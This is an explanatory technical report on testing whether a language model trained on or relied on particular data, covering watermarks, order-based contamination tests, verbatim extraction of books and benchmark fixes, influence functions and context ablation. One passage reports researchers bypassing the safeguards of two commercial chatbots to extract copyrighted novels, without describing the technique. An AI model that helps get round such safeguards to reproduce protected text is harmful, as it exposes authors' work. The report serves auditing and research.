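A watermark spreads the random choice through the whole text instead of putting it in one string. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words), and the software that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text also comes to favour them. The owner then counts the green tokens in the model's output and calculates how likely that count would be by chance. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green tokens when about 9 would be expected by chance, a result with a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

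Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected watermarks reliably when watermarked text made up as little as 5% of the training text. That is a small share of a fine-tuning set but far more than most claimants could contribute to pretraining. For Olmo 3, 5% of the pretraining data would be 275 billion tokens. Watermarking also requires the author to let software choose some of the words, which a novelist might refuse.

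### Tests that use random order

Some datasets contain a random choice that can serve as a marker, though nobody planted it for that purpose. For example, the questions in a benchmark often have no natural order, but everyone who downloads the file gets them in the same one. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used this shared order to test for contamination, meaning that a model has trained on the questions used to evaluate it. If all orders were equally likely when the file was compiled, a model that never saw it is no more likely to assign the highest probability to the published order than to any other.

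In its simplest form, the test compares the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order with the probabilities of m random reorderings. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model never saw the file, is

p = (1 + number of reorderings at least as probable as the published order) / (m + 1)

With 99 reorderings, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore also developed a version of the test that splits the file into about 50 blocks. For each block, it measures how much more probable the published order is than the average reordering. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This version gives much smaller p-values for the same amount of computation.

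The test's power was measured on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens that included ten shuffled test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions each. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, but detected every set that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In further runs, detection became reliable at around four copies.

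They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. Across nearly 40 tests, including those on a control model, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

The guarantee fails if the published order was not random, as when a file groups similar questions together. For example, Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, because the test flagged them for models that could not have seen them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to chat versions of three 7-billion-parameter models and flagged four multilingual benchmarks for all three. Those results are proof only as far as someone can show that the benchmarks' order was arbitrary. Oren and colleagues ask dataset authors to shuffle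 their files and announce that they did.

The developer's own training order is random too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to test whether one model derives from another. Models retain slightly more from recent training examples than from early ones, so a product secretly built on another company's model should assign slightly higher probabilities to texts that came late in that model's training. The test measures the correlation between these probabilities and the texts' positions in the training order. If the product is independent of the original training run, the random order guarantees that any correlation is due to chance, whatever the data contains.

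The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can use many texts. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 is about ten standard errors above zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo families. All but six had p-values of at most about 1 in 100 million.

This test shows which training run a model came from, whereas most claimants want to know whether a given book was in the data. It also requires at least part of the original developer's data order. It can still expose a false account of training. According to its documentation, one widely used Pythia model was trained on a version of the data without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's probabilities instead followed the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

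### Why a reproduced passage is strong evidence

A claimant who planned nothing in advance can still try extraction, which means getting the model to output its training text word for word. The usual procedure gives a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Zhang and colleagues show that this is a rank test in disguise. Let P be the set of prompts the claimant tries and U the set of plausible continuations. If all the continuations are about equally likely for a model that never saw the passage, then

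false positive rate ≲ |P| / |U|

U grows very quickly with length. If a writer could reasonably have chosen between just two words at each step, fifty steps would allow 2⁵⁰ continuations, or about 10¹⁵. A claimant who tries 1,000 prompts would then have about a one in a trillion probability of getting the true continuation by chance. Unlike the canary bound, this is an estimate, because nobody can list every plausible continuation or show that they are equally likely. For a long and unpredictable passage, though, the evidence would still be strong even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a million.

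The passage must be unpredictable as well as long, because any decent model will continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8". It also must not be widely copied. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched for passages that a small OLMo model could complete and found many software licences and other boilerplate. Completing a licence shows that the developer trained on one of its many copies, but not that the copy came from a particular owner's files. Finally, the prompt must not supply the answer, as it would if the claimant asked the model to repeat a sentence.

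Unlike the other tests in this section, extraction shows dependence as well as use, at least for the reproduced passage. The model would almost never have produced the passage if its training data had contained no copy of it. Extraction does not show whether the model relied on the source for other outputs, such as a proof or a business plan that shares no wording with it.

### Recovering whole books

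*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download for memorised text from 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the book's first few words were enough to recover almost the entire text.

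Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to refuse such requests and also filter their outputs. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) still recovered long stretches of books from four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, but the researchers first had to bypass the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

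They counted only near-exact matches with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book. By this measure, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. These figures come from each model's most successful run, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the models by how much each memorised.

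The Harry Potter results are also far from typical. Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books, most of which they chose because Llama had memorised them. Most runs on the copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely, two of them in copyright. It is hard to avoid concluding that Anthropic trained on the text of those books or a near-copy of it.

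Other recovery figures are much weaker evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books, but Cooper (2026) disputes these figures in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* had a model summarise each passage of a book, asked the fine-tuned model to expand each summary 100 times, and counted every match of five or more words with any part of the book. Cooper objects that five words can easily match by accident, and that researchers normally require at least 50 tokens, about 37 words. The summaries also contained names, events and phrases from the book, so the model could have reassembled sentences it had never seen.

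The paper's own counts support the objection. In 24 of its 243 results, the measure classed 20–51% of a book as memorised, although no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to expand. Cooper, who co-wrote both of the book studies above, accepts that the paper also found genuine extraction, including matches of several hundred words. Finding out how much of the 85–90% is real would require a negative control, in which the whole procedure is run on books published after the models were trained. This would show how high the measure goes when memorisation is impossible.

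### Exact fixes from SWE-bench Verified

Reproduced text has also discredited a major benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that require a model to fix faults in real open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that every leading model tested could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

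OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code change for one task from a snippet of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for another and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier.

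These examples vary in strength. A competent programmer might have written GPT-5.2's fix, a two-line check, from the description alone, but nobody could guess a task's content from its identifier. GPT-5, which asked the questions, had also seen the correct fixes and might have revealed them. OpenAI used a second model to check for such leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand, but did not say how many of the 500 tasks were affected.

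One case comes close to an accidental canary. The hidden tests for a SWE-bench Verified task in Django, a web framework, required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. Django's programmers chose the name arbitrarily, so the model must have learned it from Django's code, its release notes or something based on them, though not necessarily from the benchmark. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it had excluded SWE-bench Verified from training, even if its model had learned the answers from the public software behind the benchmark.

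OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete fix. OpenAI later noted that the best models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The scores alone cannot show how much of that rise came from skill and how much from exposure to the answers.

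### Completing text that was not in the training set

In the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, new models still completed many passages after the team had deleted every exact copy from the training data. They therefore distinguish completion, in which the model produces the right continuation, from extraction, which also requires that the text was in the training set.

Liu and colleagues found no completions that looked like creative invention, only the effects of near-copies and predictable patterns, so their results do not mean that models can invent long passages that match a book. The continuations were also half the usual minimum length for a claim of extraction. But near-copies can supply long passages too. In the team's experiment with garbled texts, randomly switching capitals and small letters also worked, although it gives the model quite different tokens. Larger models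 generally did better, so today's commercial models are probably at least as able to reproduce text from near-copies.

A completed passage therefore shows that the wording reached the training data in some form, but not that the claimant's own file was there. A famous paragraph may have come from reviews or collections of quotations, but this is much less plausible for 95.8% of a novel, in order. If the dispute covers derived data as well as exact copies, it hardly matters whether the claimant's own file was used, because wording that came through near-copies still contradicts a claim that the developer used nothing made from the text.

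Claimants can at least rule out predictability as the explanation for a completion by giving the same prompt to a model that cannot have seen the text. If that model also completes the passage, the completion is poor evidence of use. Liu and colleagues did something similar with GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on other data.

### When silence supports a denial

An ordinary rank for a claimant's canary is usually weak evidence that the developer did not use the claimant's text, and so is a failure to extract that text. For example, if a test of a single 100-token trap with 1,000 copies has 8% power and a 1% false positive rate, a negative result would lower the probability of use only from 50% to 48%.

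A negative result from the thirty pooled traps is more informative, since the test would detect them about 99% of the time. It would lower the probability of use from 50% to about 1%, but only if the traps survived the developer's data cleaning. If there is a 20% chance that the developer kept the books but removed the traps, a negative result leaves the probability of use at about 17%, and adding more traps would barely reduce it.

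How often cleaning removes a trap depends on the method. Meeus and colleagues report that common filters for low-quality or improbable text did not affect their traps. Most developers remove duplicates by comparing whole documents, which also leaves traps in place. Removing repeated passages within documents would remove them, but takes far more computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of a trap, which a search for exact repeats would miss.

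Some benchmark authors put a known canary string in their files so that developers can recognise and exclude them. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by such strings. A model may not have learned the string because the developer followed good practice and dropped every file containing it, or because the developer deleted only the string and trained on the rest.

Failing to extract a text doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on it, either. A model can memorise text and still refuse to output it, as GPT-4.1 may have done after the first chapter. Cooper describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then recovered pieces of New York Times articles from it. Most text is also memorised too weakly to extract, particularly if it appeared only once in the training data, so extraction will probably fail even when a developer did train on a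 typical book.

As with membership inference, a negative result is worth more if the same test finds data known to be in the model. Oren and colleagues planted test sets in a small model's training data, and their order test caught sets with ten copies. They therefore consider it unlikely that the public models had seen most of the benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times. This inference holds only if the public models memorise at least as well as the small one. A developer could get stronger evidence by planting canaries in its own data at each stage of training, in various numbers of copies. If the test finds the developer's canaries with four copies but misses the claimant's with fifty, the developer has good evidence that the claimant's text did not go through the same process unchanged.

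But the text may have reached the model in another form. A program that summarises a conversation or turns it into exercises will almost certainly drop a meaningless string, and will usually change the wording so much that extraction and order tests fail too. If the planner had pasted a random code into every chat, none of the forty practice problems would have contained it.

The planner could have tossed coins to settle details that make no practical difference, such as whether the rule handles ties by depot number or by departure time, and kept a dated record of the tosses. Because these details are part of the method, a paraphrase that preserved the method might preserve them too. With twenty such choices, a model that had not learned from the chats would have about a one in a million chance of matching them all. Since nobody else reads a private chat, the choices could hardly have reached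 the developer by another route. If a model gave the rule with different details, that would prove little, because the paraphrase could have changed them.

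## Training data attribution and influence functions

Training data attribution means estimating how much a training item changed a particular output. Two sides can disagree about this even when they agree that the item was in the training data. Most methods take a finished model and score every training item for a chosen output, which avoids retraining the model once per item.

### The leave-one-out effect

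Let D be the training data, x the disputed item, and q the disputed output together with its prompt. The leave-one-out effect of x on q is

LOO(x) = average L(q) after training on D without x − average L(q) after training on D

where L(q) is the model's loss on the output and each average covers repeated training runs. A positive value means that x made the output more likely. This is counterfactual dependence again, with the change measured in loss rather than in probability.

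Removing one training item usually has a tiny effect on a model. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) argues that when the data contains billions of items, removing one is unlikely to change the model's outputs by a statistically significant amount. *RL-IF* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, deleting a single record also often changes almost nothing, while repeated training runs differ considerably.

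### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model, using calculus instead of retraining. Statisticians developed it for simple models in the 1970s. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give the derivation, which has five steps:

1. Describe training as a search for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over all N items, J(θ) = (1/N) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Call the best weights θ*.
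2. Reduce the importance of x by an amount ε, so that training minimises J(θ) − ε × L(x, θ) instead. With ε = 0 nothing changes, and with ε = 1/N the item x drops out completely.
3. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. The new best weights θ(ε) therefore satisfy ∇J(θ(ε)) − ε × ∇L(x, θ(ε)) = 0, where the gradient ∇ lists the slopes for all the weights.
4. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The result is dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*). Here H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how J curves around θ*.
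5. Multiply by 1/N, which corresponds to removing x entirely, and by the gradient of the loss on q, which converts the change in the weights into a change in that loss:

LOO(x) ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

The gradient for x gives the direction in which removing x pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian adjusts how far they move, so that they move further in directions that the rest of the data constrains weakly. The gradient for q measures how sensitive the output is to that movement.

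We can check the formula on a model with a single weight, θ. Suppose we fit θ to 100 numbers whose average is 10, using the loss ½(θ − z)² for each number z. The best θ is then the average, 10. One of the numbers is 60. Its gradient is 10 − 60 = −50 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it would change θ by −50/100, or −0.5. The average of the other 99 numbers is about 9.495, so the true change is about −0.505.

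### Where large networks break the assumptions

The derivation depends on three assumptions:

- *Training reached a minimum.* Step 3 sets the slope to zero. Developers often stop training before that point, to save computing power or to avoid overfitting.
- *The minimum is unique.* Step 4 divides by H, which is safe only if J curves upwards in every direction. A network with more weights than it needs has many equally good solutions, so H is flat in some directions and has no inverse.
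- *The effect follows a straight line.* Step 5 takes the slope at ε = 0 and extends it to ε = 1/N, ignoring any change in the slope along the way.

*Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the original formula is undefined for modern networks. Practitioners replace the Hessian H with a Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no negative curvature, and add a constant λ to its diagonal. This damping makes the matrix invertible, but it also keeps the weights close to their current values.

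The repaired formula has a poor record of predicting the results of retraining. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi called influence functions fragile after finding that their accuracy depended on a network's width and depth, on training settings and even on the choice of test item. To find the cause, Bae and colleagues later retrained each network they studied 20 times, each time leaving out a different random training example. For five classifiers of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the predicted effects and those of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, where 0 is chance. Predictions and retraining agreed well for logistic regression, a simple model that meets the assumptions.

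Most of the discrepancy arose because retraining and the formula measure different things. Retraining starts from random weights, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the trained weights, and damping restricts that move further. If the original training stopped early, retraining can also mix the effect of removing x with the effect of training for longer. Errors from the straight-line approximation and the shortcuts for inverting H contributed much less.

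Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula fairly accurately estimates a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). A developer could measure the PBRF directly by continuing to train the finished model to raise its loss on x, while penalising changes in its weights and in its predictions on the training data. On the same five classifiers, the formula's rank correlation with the PBRF was between 0.52 and 0.99. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also interprets the formula as an estimate of the PBRF.

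A claimant wants to know what the model would have done if it had never trained on x, but the PBRF describes what the finished model would do after a small push away from x. If the model learned a method from x early on and later training built on it, a small push at the end might not remove much of its effect. Bae and colleagues defend influence functions as a way to find influential or mislabelled examples. In a dispute, a high score is therefore a good reason to investigate a document, but neither side can present the score as the result of retraining.

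### EK-FAC, TRAK and datamodels

Even the repaired formula is impractical to compute directly. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, and scoring every training item requires a gradient for each one. Three well-known methods reduce the work in different ways.

EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates the layer's full table of curvature values by combining two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer of the small language model GPT-2 with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full table would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about 10 million in total.

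TRAK compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries, then applies the influence formula to these lists. A developer can store the lists and reuse them for many outputs. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compressed the gradients further and scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters. This shows that the computation is feasible at a commercial scale, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. At that size, they judged quality by the tail-patch score, a proxy that takes less computation. It measures how much an extra training step on the top-ranked examples raises the probability of the output.

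Datamodels estimate each training item's influence without using gradients. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts a model's output based on which items were in its subset. Each item's coefficient is its score. This method measures the effects of real retraining, but it requires training so many models that it is impractical when the models are large.

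### How researchers test the scores

The usual measure of quality is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares predictions with actual retraining. Researchers compute it in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, 1% of the items.
2. For each subset, predict how its removal would change the loss on q by adding up the scores of its items.
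3. Retrain the model without each subset and measure the actual change.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, usually averaged over many different outputs.

An LDS of 1 means that the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and an LDS of 0 is no better than chance. LDS does not measure whether the predicted changes were the right size. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC before plotting them in *MAGIC*, because the original predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

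Older methods scored badly on this test. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the training data of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, these methods reached an LDS of about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned on instructions, the methods did no better than guessing.

MAGIC works backwards through the recorded training run, one step at a time, and calculates exactly how a slight change in the importance of each item would have altered the final loss on q. It does not assume that training reached a minimum or that the minimum is unique, but it still makes the straight-line assumption. It reached an LDS of 0.96 on the image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B.

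Two later studies examined how far this success extends. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) confirmed the high scores for fine-tuning and introduced SPELL, a version that covers many outputs with fewer backward passes. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel et al., 2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and tested MAGIC on full runs and short stretches of training.

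| Method | Model | Training covered | LDS | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | ResNet-9 | Full run | 0.25 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Earlier methods | Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning | About 0 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9 | Full run | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | Language model, 92 million parameters | Fine-tuning | 0.995 | Chen and colleagues |
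| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 outputs | Same 92-million model | Fine-tuning | 0.55 | Chen and colleagues |
| MAGIC | Language model, 152 million parameters | Stretches of 100 steps | 0.86–0.99 | Lee and colleagues |
| MAGIC, stabilised | Language model, 86 million parameters | Full run | 0.17–0.22 | Lee and colleagues |

The full run failed because the calculated effect grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards through training, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps. About 45% of the scores overflowed the computer's number format. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but they barely predicted the results of retraining. MAGIC therefore provides good evidence about data added in a short fine-tuning stage, but no method in the table has worked for pretraining a language model, even a tiny one.

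MAGIC also costs 3–5 times as much as the training run for each output examined, which would be about $8–14 million per answer for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model. A verifier who already knows which text is in dispute would therefore do better to retrain the model without it. MAGIC is more useful when nobody knows which of a million texts mattered, since one calculation scores them all.

### One model or the average model

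Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data, and estimate how this particular model would have turned out without x. The leave-one-out effect defined above is an average over many possible runs, and the two can differ a great deal. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rank correlation between the scores was at most 0.09, so a text's importance in one run was a poor guide to its importance in another.

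Training is sensitive enough that removing an unrelated text might change the output as much as removing x did. So although a claimant might reasonably say that only the actual model matters, since it produced the output, the score for x needs to be compared with scores for unrelated texts or averaged over several runs. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which applied MAGIC to Wikipedia edits, used several seeds because scores from one seed can contain noise that the method's internal checks do not detect.

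Results for whole categories of data are more stable than results for individual examples. In the arithmetic experiment, worked examples had unusually strong effects in every run, even though the top-ranked examples changed. A claim that a model relied on a publisher's textbooks is therefore easier to support than a claim that it relied on a particular page.

### Overdetermination

An output is overdetermined when two or more items would each have been enough to produce it. Suppose two near-identical forum posts, A and B, are the only texts that explain how to fix a certain pump. A developer trains four versions of a model and asks each for the fix many times:

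| Training data includes | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Both posts | 90% |
| A only | 88% |
| B only | 88% |
| Neither | 2% |

The leave-one-out effect of each post is 2 percentage points. Adding the two effects suggests that removing both posts would cost 4 points, but it actually costs 88. With a and b for the fraction of each post removed, from 0 to 1, the simplest formula that fits all four results is

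p = 0.90 − 0.02a − 0.02b − 0.84ab

An influence function estimates the terms with a or b alone and leaves out the last term, which describes how the posts substitute for each other. Even a perfect leave-one-out measurement would have this problem, because removing one post actually changes very little. Data Shapley, which averages each item's effect over every order in which the items could be added, would credit each post with 44 points, but it generally needs many trained models.

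A method could score 0.97 on the LDS and still be badly wrong about duplicates, because the LDS would hardly reveal the problem. If researchers remove a random 1% of the data, they remove both posts in only about 1 in 10,000 subsets. Chen and colleagues used 300 retrained models for each removal size, so a test like theirs would probably never include a subset with both posts removed.

Repetition also makes relevant documents harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, TRAK identified the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%.

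They trace much of this failure to how the methods calculate gradients. The standard gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the correct token. If p is 0.99, the token contributes only a hundredth of what it would under the alternative they propose, so a fact the model has learned thoroughly produces almost no signal. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document improved the success rate by 35–72 percentage points. These changes help identify all the copies but do not measure the effect of removing them together.

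In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the average score of the worked examples was close to zero because helpful and harmful ones cancelled out. Yet when the team deleted all of them from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same amount of random data. The two results are not directly comparable, because the scores covered only 100 steps and the deletion covered eight passes over the data. But a developer who reported only the average score would have greatly understated how much the model relied on the worked examples.

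A low score for one document is therefore weak support for a claim that the model did not rely on the data. In the planner's case, each of the forty practice problems could have a score near zero because the other thirty-nine teach the same rule. All forty scores would be accurate, even though the model would almost never produce the rule without the problems. To support a claim of no reliance, the developer would have to identify every near-copy and everything derived from the chats, remove them all at once, and measure the result.

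### A proved error bound, under a condition

Influence functions leave out the interaction terms needed to predict, without retraining, the effect of removing a group of training examples. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives a method that includes these terms and proves a bound on its error. One intended use is in disputes over model output that resembles an artist's work. The developer would find all of the artist's work in the training data, and the method would predict how likely the same output would have been without it.

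The method treats the model's output as a function of how much of each training item is missing, and expands it into first-order, second-order and higher terms. The 0.84ab in the pump example is a second-order term. Storing every second-order term is impossible, since a trillion items have about 10²⁴ ordered pairs. Gunn instead reruns training many times, making small random changes to the importance of all items at once, and records how the final weights respond. These records can later be used to estimate how removing any chosen group of items would change any chosen output.

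For a group of up to d items, the theorem guarantees that

error ≤ ε × α(4√d), with probability at least 1 − δ

where the developer chooses ε and δ. The function α describes how stable training is: the size of the r-th order terms must be at most α(B)/Bʳ for every positive B. If the higher terms shrink quickly, α stays small and the bound is useful. If they do not, the theorem still holds, but the permitted error may be too large to say anything about the output.

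Gunn tested this condition only on microgpt, a tiny program that learns to generate names, where the terms shrank quickly. In one test, the method predicted how deleting the 18 names that contain an "x" would change the model's loss on "max", and including higher-order terms gave better predictions than a linear approximation. Gunn did not measure how α changes with the size of the model or its training data, so the guarantee does not yet cover any commercial model.

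The amount of computation is another obstacle. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas in the proof give about 62,000 passes through training, each of which takes more compute than an ordinary run. The demonstration used 500, so that figure may be far higher than necessary. Even 500 passes would make sense only for a developer who expected a great many disputes about the same model, since retraining without one claimant's data takes far fewer.

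### Matching text is not the same as finding causes

Searching the training data for the words of the output takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. It searches each model's full training data, which for the largest is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

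The search is fast because the team sorted every position in the data in advance by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. For each position in the answer, the tool looks up the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the data. It keeps the passages that are longest and contain the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and answer.

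A match proves that those words are in the training data, which can be enough to refute a claim that particular data was not included, but it does not show that the model needed them. In one of the tool's published examples, a model solving a competition problem writes out the standard calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10. The same line appears in its post-training data, but the model could easily have learned that calculation elsewhere. The team warns users not to conclude that the retrieved documents caused the output.

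Finding no match is also weak evidence that the model did not rely on a text, because the model may have learned an idea from the text and expressed it in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that just renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks it into short fragments that many documents share, so OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first.

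Causal methods can find influential documents that share few words with the output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compared its gradient method with word matching by retraining small models without the 20, 50 or 100 texts that each method ranked highest. Removing the gradient method's texts raised the loss on the output more, though the paper tested only four outputs. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, however, a standard text search outperformed most of the gradient methods, because each invented fact had a distinctive name. A sensible investigation would use both approaches to collect candidate documents, then test the candidates as a group by retraining without them.

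### Who can run these methods

A claimant who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use any of these methods, because they need gradients, training data or both. With open weights, anyone can calculate the gradients for a disputed text and an output, but the curvature term also requires the training data or a good substitute for it. The formula gives a score for any text, including one the model never trained on, so a high score from an outsider's calculation does not show that the developer used the text.

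MAGIC and Gunn's method also require the training code, the order of the data and the ability to reproduce the run exactly. OLMoTrace works without the weights but requires every document from every stage of training. For fully open models such as OLMo, an independent researcher with enough computing power could meet these requirements. For a closed model, only the developer can meet them, unless a court or an agreement gives an auditor the same access.

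In most disputes, then, the developer would calculate the score and would benefit from a low one. It could choose a method that gives low scores to almost everything, or score copies of a document separately when they affected the model only in combination. A verifier can guard against the first, as with canaries, by checking that the method detects planted documents with a known, strong effect. Guarding against the second requires searching the training data for copies and derived texts, and the verifier should run or supervise that search.

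## What a model used while producing an answer

A model also draws on text it receives while working. This text, called the context, can include the user's prompt, retrieved documents, search results, notes saved from earlier conversations (often called memory) and messages from other AI agents. Dependence on the context is much easier to measure than dependence on training data, because a tester can delete a document from the input and run the same model again.

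### Removing an item and running the model again

Let C be the context, s the disputed item in it, q the question, and O the set of outputs that the dispute is about. The size of the dependence is

Δ = Pr(output in O, given q and C) − Pr(output in O, given q and C without s)

The model's output is partly random, so the tester has to run it many times both with and without the data. Suppose a purchasing assistant reads ten documents, one of them a confidential price list, and recommends Supplier B. It makes the same recommendation in 140 of 200 runs with the price list and 60 of 200 runs without it. The difference between the two rates, Δ, is 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.05. The price list clearly affected the recommendation, although the assistant would sometimes have recommended Supplier B without it.

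A model will almost never repeat a long answer word for word, so the tester can instead calculate the probability of the original text with and without the item, which takes one pass through the model per version. If the probability falls when the item is removed, this shows that the item affected the wording, but the conclusion might have been the same without it.

Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

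Agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools, are harder to test. If the purchasing assistant read the price list and then searched for reviews of Supplier B, deleting only the price list from its final input would leave the reviews in place and understate the effect. The tester has to restart the agent from just before it opened the price list and let it redo every later step without the list. Removing a whole tool can overstate the effect. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), which studies an agent that queries databases, points out that such tests assume the rest of the agent's environment stays the same. That assumption fails if the agent can see the state of the database only through the missing tool.

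### ContextCite

Removing every sentence of a long prompt in turn takes one run per sentence. ContextCite needs far fewer runs because it removes many sentences at once:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Make 32 or more versions of the context, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, calculate the probability p that the model gives to its original answer, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). This quantity has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear formula better than p does.
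4. Fit the formula log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where vᵢ is 1 if the version includes source i and 0 if it does not. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero.
5. Use the weight wᵢ as the score of source i.

The fit works with few runs because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. If k of d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k × log d. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

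In another example, a model answered that the musician Steven Wilson had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. ContextCite gave a score of 7.96 to a passage with the album's release date and 5.17 to one listing artists Wilson had worked with. According to the fitted formula, including the first passage multiplies the odds of the answer by e^7.96, or about 2,900.

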